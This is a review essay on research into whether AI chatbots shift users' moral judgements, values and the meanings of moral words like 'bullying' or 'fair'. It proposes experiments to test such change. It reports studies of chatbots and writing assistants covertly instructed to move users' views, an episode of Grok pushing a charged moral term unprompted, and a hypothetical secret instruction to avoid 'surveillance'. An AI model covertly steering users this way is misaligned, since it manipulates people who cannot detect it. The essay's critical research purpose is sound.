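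The effect on punishment was inconsistent. With both directions combined, punishment ratings shifted slightly towards the chatbot's side straight after the conversations (p = 0.026), but the difference from the neutral cases had disappeared two weeks later. When the chatbot had argued for severity, punishment ratings were not significantly higher than at the start until the follow-up. The sample was too small to establish or rule out an effect on punishment.

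Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants were unaware of the manipulation, because they rated the two chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing. But people can notice that a chatbot is trying to influence them and still like it. The researchers would have learned more by asking what participants thought the chatbot was trying to do.

### Chatbots told not to recommend anything

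Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, studied conditions closer to ordinary use, where nobody has told the chatbot to change the user's moral views. They told versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to act as a "thinking partner" that helped people reason without promoting any values or recommending a choice.

The 200 American participants each wrote advice on three real dilemmas. One dilemma was whether to take a better job in another city or stay where a partner wanted to live. They wrote the first and third pieces of advice without AI. Before writing the second, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with one of the three models for up to ten minutes, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

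After each piece of advice, participants answered a questionnaire about their values. It described people who cared about different things, and participants rated from 1 to 6 how much each person was like them. The researchers averaged the answers for personal concerns (success, power, independence and new experiences) and for social concerns (tradition, security and the welfare of others), then subtracted the social average from the personal one. Someone who averages 4.2 on personal concerns and 4.6 on social ones scores −0.4.

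Participants began with average scores between −0.29 and −0.47, so they leaned towards social concerns. Those who talked to a model moved towards personal concerns relative to those who read the summary, by 0.43 points with ChatGPT (d = 0.51), 0.38 with Claude (d = 0.46) and 0.31 with Gemini (d = 0.37). Most of the shift came from higher ratings for success and power, and people did not report caring much less about others.

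The shift was short-lived. After the third dilemma, minutes later, the groups' changes since the start differed by less than 0.1 points, and no difference was statistically significant.

The conversations affected what people wrote. Their advice resembled their own chatbot's messages more than messages from the same model to another person about the same dilemma. But Rahman and colleagues found no sign that different people's advice became more alike. Each conversation followed the participant's own questions, and participants could not paste text into their advice, which may be why their wording didn't converge as it has in experiments with writing assistants.

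It isn't clear why all three models moved people in the same direction. Rahman and colleagues suspect that commercial models share the individualistic values of rich Western countries, but they did not test whether the models' replies gave more attention to personal concerns. The conversations took about four minutes longer than reading the summary, so some of the effect could come from extra time and thought. The researchers did not score which choice people recommended, so the shift in values may not have changed anyone's advice.

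### Why some changes lasted and others did not

The obvious explanation is the instructions. The effects that lasted came from chatbots that argued for a position, and the effect that faded came from chatbots told not to. But the experiments differed in other ways too:

| | Lyu and colleagues, first experiment | Teng and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's instructions | Reason from duties or from outcomes | Make ratings stricter or more lenient | Help people think, recommend nothing |
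| Discussion | 20 dilemmas | Four cases, five minutes each | One dilemma, up to ten minutes |
| Later test | The same dilemmas | The same cases | New questions after a new dilemma |
| Time until later test | Two weeks | About two weeks | Minutes |
| Result of later test | 72% to 81% of the gain remained | No significant change from the ratings straight after | No detectable effect |

The later test may matter as much as the instructions. People who judge the same case twice can repeat a verdict they remember. Participants in Rahman and colleagues' experiment had no earlier answers to repeat, because both the dilemma and the questions were new. Lyu and colleagues' chatbots also had far more opportunity to influence people, since they took the same approach to 20 dilemmas in a row.

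Verdicts on unfamiliar cases may also be easier to change than a person's ranking of values, which usually shifts slowly over years. However, Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 30-minute exercise designed to make people value helping others still had detectable effects four weeks later. This suggests that deliberate persuasion explains part of the difference.

The effects on moral verdicts do not last unusually long. Hackenburg and colleagues followed changes in political opinion for a month. If those changes faded by the same proportion each day, about 64% of the effect remained after two weeks, slightly less than Lyu and colleagues found for moral inclinations.

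To distinguish between the explanations, researchers could randomly assign people to a chatbot that argues for duties or one that recommends nothing. They could then test half of each group on the dilemmas they discussed and the other half on new ones. If the instructions explain the effect, the first chatbot should also have a lasting effect on people's judgements of the new dilemmas.

### Verdicts, values and moral words

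These experiments measured people's verdicts on cases and their rankings of values. None measured what people mean by moral words, and the same change in a verdict can have several causes.

Teng and colleagues told the chatbot to argue for leniency by raising points such as motives, pressure and whether the harm could be undone. A participant might rate the manager who promoted his relative 8 out of 9 for immorality before talking to the chatbot, and 6 afterwards. She may now imagine that the manager had nobody else to promote, so that she is judging a different situation by the same standard. She may have decided that favouring relatives isn't so bad. Or she may now reserve the word "immoral" for people with bad motives, which is the only one of these changes that affects what she means by the word.

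People can also change their verdict without understanding anything new, as participants apparently did when Krügel and colleagues gave them recommendations without arguments. A verdict does not show how someone reasoned, either. *Robots in the moral loop*, a study of how a robot's recommendations affected military cadets, labels the cadets' choices utilitarian or deontological, although the options differed only in their expected outcomes.

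Lyu and colleagues came closest to measuring the standard people use to judge actions, because their scores depend on a pattern across 20 dilemmas. Their outcome-based chatbot may have changed how people decided whether an action was appropriate without changing their opinions on policy. But people could equally have produced the same pattern by accepting the chatbot's verdict on each dilemma separately.

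To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to ask about cases that the chatbot had never discussed and in which the facts were not in doubt. For example, they could ask residents who had discussed the rent cap whether an exam was marked fairly. Even if the residents then judged the marking differently, they might mean the same thing by "fair" but have changed their minds about what fairness requires. Researchers would therefore also have to ask the residents whether people who still gave the old answer were mistaken or were using the word in another sense.

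## Whether the evidence reaches the meanings of moral words

To find out whether AI can change the meanings of moral words, researchers would need to know what a change of meaning looks like and measure it directly.

### What would have to change

Suppose a company's rules forbid bullying and require a manager to investigate every complaint of it. An employee's colleagues play practical jokes on her and sometimes carry on after she has asked them to stop. The manager said last year that this was not bullying, but this year he says it is.

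He may have learned something about the case. If he discovers that one of the jokers is trying to drive her out of her job, he can change his opinion of the case, and so his answer, without changing how he uses the word "bullying", because he always counted deliberate persecution as bullying.

Or he may have learned nothing new but begun to count humiliating behaviour as bullying even when nobody means any harm. In that case he will also apply the word to other incidents that he would not have called bullying before, such as a thoughtless nickname.

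A word can also change while everyone still applies it to the same cases. If a company stops investigating bullying complaints and sends out a leaflet instead, an accusation of bullying no longer has the same consequences.

If one manager starts using "bullying" in a new way, the word's meaning in the company changes only if his colleagues also adopt that use, expect it of one another, and keep to it after forgetting what prompted it. A convincing study would therefore need to show that, given the same facts, people apply a moral word differently or draw different conclusions from it, and that the new use is shared and lasts.

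The boundary is not always sharp. The manager might say that he was wrong last year about what bullying is, or that people meant something narrower by the word then. Only the second remark describes a change of meaning in the strict sense. The difference matters little to the employee, because the manager now investigates in either case.

### Measuring meaning without AI

Psychologists were studying such changes well before ChatGPT. Nick Haslam, of the University of Melbourne, coined the term "concept creep" for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* summarizes his account of "bullying". In the 1970s, psychologists used the word for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone with less power. Its meaning then widened horizontally, to new kinds of behaviour such as shunning, online abuse and the conduct of adults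 at work, and vertically, to milder behaviour such as single or unintended acts and acts against an equal. Haslam described similar changes in "abuse", "addiction", "mental disorder", "prejudice" and "trauma".

These case studies mainly trace how psychologists used the words. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* (McGrath and Haslam, 2020) introduces a way to measure how broadly other people apply them. McGrath and Haslam wrote 66 short descriptions of incidents and kept the 40 that worked best, ten each for bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma. The practical jokes above come from one of them. Another, from the trauma set, describes a fifteen-year-old who struggles to make friends after his family moves away. People rate how strongly they agree that each incident is an example of the concept, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), and a higher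 average indicates a broader concept.

Among 350 Americans, the average was 4.58 for bullying and 3.53 for mental disorder. People who applied one of the four words broadly tended to apply the others broadly too, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.47. Some people may agree with statements more readily, or put more things into any category, so McGrath and Haslam also built a test of how broadly people use words that have nothing to do with harm. Giving the scale once allows researchers to compare people with one another, but to detect a change they would have to give it more than once to the same people or to similar groups.

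To study longer periods, researchers use old texts and check which words appear near a given word. If "trauma" once appeared mostly near "war" and "injury" and now often appears near "exam" and "breakup", writers have probably extended it to milder events. *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?* is a corpus study of this kind, about two words that people use for both everyday feelings and illnesses. *BERT's Conceptual Cartography* (2024) uses BERT, an early language model, to map the different ways people use a single word, on the grounds that anyone who wants to improve a concept should first learn how people use it now.

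A word's neighbours can also change because writers have moved on to a new subject, as Miletić and Falk had to allow for in papers on language technology. If models wrote much of the text produced since 2022, the contexts of "harm" could shift even though no person uses the word differently.

### When clear cases become rare

People can also change their standards without anyone suggesting new ones. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked 84 Harvard students to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 proposals for experiments. The researchers had used other people's ratings to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant, tell them it relieved itching, and record their reactions when it caused itching instead.

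Half the students saw unethical proposals at a constant rate of one in three. The other half saw them at the same rate for the first 96 proposals, after which the rate fell in stages to about 4%. Over the last 72 proposals, the second group saw about three unethical ones, while the first group saw about 24. The second group began to reject ambiguous proposals that they would have approved at the start, while the first group's standards did not change.

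Levari and colleagues conclude that the students' concept of "unethical" had expanded. However, the students pressed keys marked "approve" and "reject", and never had to apply the word "unethical". Some may have kept the same meaning of the word but become stricter about what to allow, or assumed that a board should reject a certain share of what it sees.

Other experiments in the series make the last explanation less likely, at least for simpler concepts. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue, even if researchers had told them this would happen or had paid them to be consistent. When blue dots became more common, people called fewer borderline dots blue. All these shifts happened to individuals within one session, so they do not show that a group would come to share a new standard or keep it.

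The results suggest that AI could alter moral judgement without using any moral words. If a website has a model delete the most abusive messages before its human moderators see the rest, the moderators will see mostly mild cases and may begin to remove messages they would once have allowed. The website could check for this by occasionally having them judge the same set of old messages.

### A biased AI and sad faces

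*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) comes closer to showing AI changing what people apply a word to, though the word was "sad" and the AI was an image classifier. Fifty people saw each group of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the group was, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

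The researchers then trained the classifier on these answers, and it called 65% of new groups more sad. It exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent. When a classifier cannot predict individual answers well, it can score better by leaning towards the more common one. In an extreme test, the researchers trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", and it answered "more sad" every time.

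Another 50 people first judged groups of faces on their own and said "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more groups. Each time they gave an answer, saw the classifier's, and could change theirs. Their first answers became steadily more biased, from 50.7% "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the classifier's answer for the same faces, so they were not copying it case by case.

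People who saw other people's answers instead did not become significantly more biased. The human answers were less biased than the classifier's, which accounts for part of the difference. Beliefs about the source also mattered, since people did become more biased when Glickman and Sharot presented the human answers as an AI's.

After an hour or so with a biased machine, people called more of the same kind of faces "more sad". But they had only half a second to look, and may have picked up a habit of guessing "sad" when unsure. Asking them afterwards to label single faces without a time limit would show whether their idea of a sad face had changed. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the bias lasted. They could measure it only because they knew the true average of each group of faces, and no such average exists for fairness.

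In another of their experiments, people saw AI-generated pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed White men. They then picked a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. The pictures changed which example came to mind, but presumably not what people meant by "financial manager". AI could similarly affect moral words such as "harm" by changing which cases people think of first. Their definitions of those words might change later or not at all.

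### From style words to moral words

The argument that AI can change moral meanings usually combines several findings. People pick up words from models, AI help changes how their texts frame an issue, conversations with chatbots move their moral judgements, and a few companies' models reach a large part of humanity. The conclusion is that, if all this is true, models can also change the shared meaning of words like "harm" or "fair".

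The evidence that people pick up words concerns words like "delve" and swaps such as "mug" for "cup". People can copy a new word after hearing it a few times, but to learn a new use of an old word, they need to see which cases the word now covers.

The framing experiments compared texts that people wrote with and without AI, but did not test whether people kept framing issues the same way when they later wrote alone. Framing could still affect meaning through examples. If chatbots turn most letters about fairness into discussions of average rents, readers may come to judge fairness by averages rather than by what happened to one tenant. Levari and colleagues showed that the cases people see can shift their standards, which makes this more plausible. However, they varied how many bad cases people saw, not how the cases were described.

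The lasting changes in moral judgement were about cases that people had discussed with the chatbot. If the meaning of a moral word had changed for them, their judgements should also have changed on cases they had not discussed. Rahman and colleagues could not detect a shift after giving people a new dilemma.

The claim about reach is stronger, and it matters most for meaning, because meanings have to be shared. Han points out that millions of people hold separate private conversations with a chatbot, while a single provider shapes the chatbot's side of them all. A chatbot could therefore influence many people in the same direction without their discussing it with each other. That requires models to be consistent, but two OpenAI models released months apart gave very different advice about the trolley problem. Even so, most of the models Kirgis tested put more weight on care and fairness than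 Americans do, so competing products might still all widen the meaning of "harm".

Even if each part of the argument were secure, the evidence for the parts would still come from different people, words and models. None of these studies followed one moral word from a model's answers into a user's own speech, then into her judgement of a new case, and then to her friends. Han similarly argues that evidence of convergence in people's language cannot show that their thinking has converged, and that researchers need separate measures of how people organize concepts, judge and reason.

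As Juzek noted, researchers studying AI-associated words have mostly counted them. Miletić and Falk examined the contexts in which words appear, but only for ordinary verbs, and the chatbot experiments measured verdicts and values. None of these studies applied Haslam's or Levari's methods to a moral word, so they provide no direct evidence on whether AI has changed the meanings of moral words.

### Two readings of the same evidence

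Some researchers think the spread of marker words is the start of a much larger change. An earlier version of the podcast study by Yakura and colleagues, with data up to May 2024, describes the traits people take from AI as "irreversibly embedded" in human culture. It suggests that people who adopt the words models favour might also absorb ways of thinking that come with them, though it acknowledges that the mechanism is unknown and could be simple imitation. The word "irreversibly" was premature, since "delve" fell back to its expected level in science podcasts in the later data.

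Anderson and colleagues describe a "seep-in" effect, in which repeated exposure makes a word part of someone's language even though it did not reflect their preferences. They consider this fairly harmless for vocabulary, but worry that political and social beliefs could seep in the same way, especially from models that malicious people control. They argue by analogy, since they counted words and did not measure beliefs. They also accept that there may be little reason to worry if the new words spread through ordinary language change.

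The marker words have little content. A scientist who writes "delve into" instead of "examine" has made the same claim, and nobody's rights depend on the choice. This is a good reason not to treat the words as early signs of moral change. It is also part of the case for the deflationary reading, that a few style words came and went.

The reading also assumes that fashions in wording fade. Anderson and colleagues report that "delve" fell from about 22 to 15 uses per million words in PubMed abstracts between 2024 and early 2025. But people could reject "delve" because they had learned to recognize it as typical of AI. If "harm" gradually came to cover milder cases, sentences containing it would still look normal, so readers would have no odd word to object to. The decline of "delve" is therefore weak evidence of how long a change of meaning would last.

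Finally, people argue about moral words in a way they do not argue about "meticulous". An employee whose joke a chatbot labels as bullying has good reason to object. But arguments do not always prevent a change in meaning. *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention* recounts the complaint of the sociologists Miles and Brown that "racism", which after the Second World War mainly meant belief in the superiority of some races, had come to cover any process that keeps a subordinate group excluded. The wider use has spread despite decades of dispute.

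The deflationary reading is the better account of what researchers have measured so far, but extending it to meanings would be a mistake, because researchers have hardly measured them. The meaning of "bullying" took decades to widen, and ChatGPT has existed for four years, so a real change could still be too small to find.

### Power over concepts

The worry about moral meanings is partly about who gets to set them. The philosopher Matthew Shields introduced the term "conceptual domination" for one way of abusing that power. In *Conceptual Domination*, he argues that philosophers too readily assume that people who dispute a concept are trying to find the best account of it, when some only want an account that serves their interests and use institutions to impose it.

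His main example is the word "torture". United States policy banned torture, and the United Nations defined it as inflicting severe suffering to punish someone or obtain information. In 2002, a Justice Department memo said physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. Under that definition, interrogators could waterboard prisoners without torturing them. The legal scholar David Luban later told Congress that the memos seemed to have been "reverse engineered" to approve waterboarding. The memos left out a case in which a court had upheld convictions for it.

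Shields's other example is a 2017 bill on pyramid schemes, in which people make money by recruiting others instead of selling anything. Courts had treated a company as a possible pyramid scheme if nobody outside its network bought its products. The bill appeared to ban such schemes, but it counted members of the network as genuine customers. Industry lobbyists had helped draft it.

Shields suggests looking for four signs of conceptual domination: very poor reasoning, using authority to settle the question, refusing to face qualified critics, and hidden interests. None of these proves domination by itself, and sincere people can be mistaken about their own motives.

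By this definition, a company that merely trains its chatbot badly does not dominate anyone. It would come much closer to domination if it tried to avoid regulation by secretly instructing the chatbot never to call the company's data collection "surveillance", because it would be using its position to impose a convenient concept.

Republican political philosophers (the tradition, not the American party) have a broader idea of domination. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies their idea to AI, explains that they think freedom requires more than being left alone. A landlord who could evict his tenant whenever he liked, but never does, isn't interfering with her, yet she has good reason to keep him happy. In their view, he dominates her because nothing checks his power, whether or not he uses it.

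If the same holds for concepts, a company could dominate its users just by being able to change what moral words mean to them without anyone being able to stop it. For Shields, domination also requires an attempt to impose a concept for the wrong reasons. He builds on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, whose account falls between the two. She holds that people are dominated when others can determine the conditions of their lives without giving them a say, including through the side effects of what those others do. A change in meaning caused by an accident of training could therefore count as domination for Young but not for Shields.

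In *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation* (2022), Matthieu Queloz and Friedemann Bieber argue that in a liberal democracy it should by default be hard for anyone to change other people's concepts. They accept that some control over concepts is useful, as when a profession agrees on its technical terms. A chatbot that made it easy to change people's concepts would remove a safeguard, even if its developer only wanted to improve those concepts.

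### What the evidence shows about that power

Developers can change which words their models use, as they did with "goblin". With a hidden instruction, they can also make a writing assistant favour one side, or make a chatbot argue from duties or outcomes. There is good evidence that such changes to the model can change users' opinions, but the evidence that they can change what users apply a word to is almost all about sad faces.

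There is little sign of intent. Anderson and colleagues treat the words that models overuse as a likely by-product of training, and OpenAI's engineers had to investigate why its models kept mentioning goblins. The episode in which Grok kept bringing up a "white genocide" in South Africa is more worrying, because the chatbot applied one of the gravest moral words to a particular case, unprompted. The episode lacks the pattern over time that Shields looks for, but it shows that a company's chatbot can press a moral word on its users.

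ChatGPT alone had more than 100 million users within two months of its release. But few conversations with chatbots touch on politics or social issues, and people who dislike one company's chatbot can switch to another. On the republican view, that choice is a check on a company only if the alternatives differ, so it would offer little protection if every developer's training pushed the meaning of "harm" or "fair" in the same direction.

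People's ability to notice that they have been influenced is probably the weakest check. Few users of slanted writing assistants recognized the slant, and warnings about it did not help. Glickman and Sharot had people estimate how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. An accurate algorithm improved their estimates as much as a biased one distorted them, yet people reported that the accurate one had influenced them more. Someone whose use of "fair" has drifted has no measurement to check it against, and if her friends use the same chatbot, their agreement will reassure her.

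The evidence therefore supports concern about unchecked power more than it supports a charge of conceptual domination in Shields's sense. Even that concern applies only if a power to change moral meanings exists.

### An experiment that could detect a change of meaning

McGrath and Haslam's scale would make such an experiment fairly simple. Researchers could give office workers an assistant to use for their everyday messages and notes for three months. For a random half, the assistant would use "bullying" broadly, including for repeated teasing. For the rest, it would call the same behaviour "teasing" and keep "bullying" for deliberate persecution. Both versions would describe events in the same detail and recommend the same response, so that they differed only in how they used the word.

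Before the three months, straight after them and half a year later, everyone would judge new incidents without the assistant. The descriptions would contain all the relevant facts, so that nobody had to imagine missing ones. For each incident, people would say whether it was bullying and how wrong it was. They would also say what a company should do about bullying in general. Different explanations predict different patterns of answers in the group with the broad assistant:

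| What has changed | Calls more incidents bullying | Judges the incidents more wrong | Changes view of what should follow from bullying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word covers more cases | Yes | No | No |
| Moral opinions have become stricter | Possibly | Yes | Possibly |
| The word has lost force | Possibly | No | Yes, towards milder responses |
| People agree more readily with any statement | Yes | Yes | Depends on the wording |

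Questions about "trauma", which neither assistant would treat unusually, would help identify people who had merely become more agreeable. The patterns could still overlap, because calling something bullying may make it seem worse and so change people's moral opinions. To help separate them, researchers could ask some participants how wrong each incident was before the word "bullying" appeared anywhere. They could also ask participants whether someone who gave the opposite answer was mistaken about the incident or was using the word differently.

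The experiment would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect (d = 0.2) at the usual 5% threshold. Scores for bullying on McGrath and Haslam's scale had a standard deviation of 0.74, so an effect of that size would be a difference of only 0.15 points on the six-point scale.

To find out whether a new use becomes shared, researchers could assign each team one version of the assistant and give it to only half the team's members. If the other members also began to apply "bullying" more broadly, the new use would have spread from person to person. This design would need more participants, because teammates influence one another and so provide less independent evidence.

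Outside the laboratory, researchers could study how users respond to model updates. Han predicts that when a new version of a model sharply changes how often it uses a word, the model's heavy users will follow after a delay. The same test would work for meaning. Researchers could give each new version the 40 incidents from McGrath and Haslam's scale, record which ones it labels as bullying or trauma, and put the same incidents to a panel of its users every few months. If the users' answers changed after the model's did, and changed most among the heaviest users, the model would be a likely cause. Researchers would have to start before the next update, because they cannot reliably measure afterward what people used to mean by a word.
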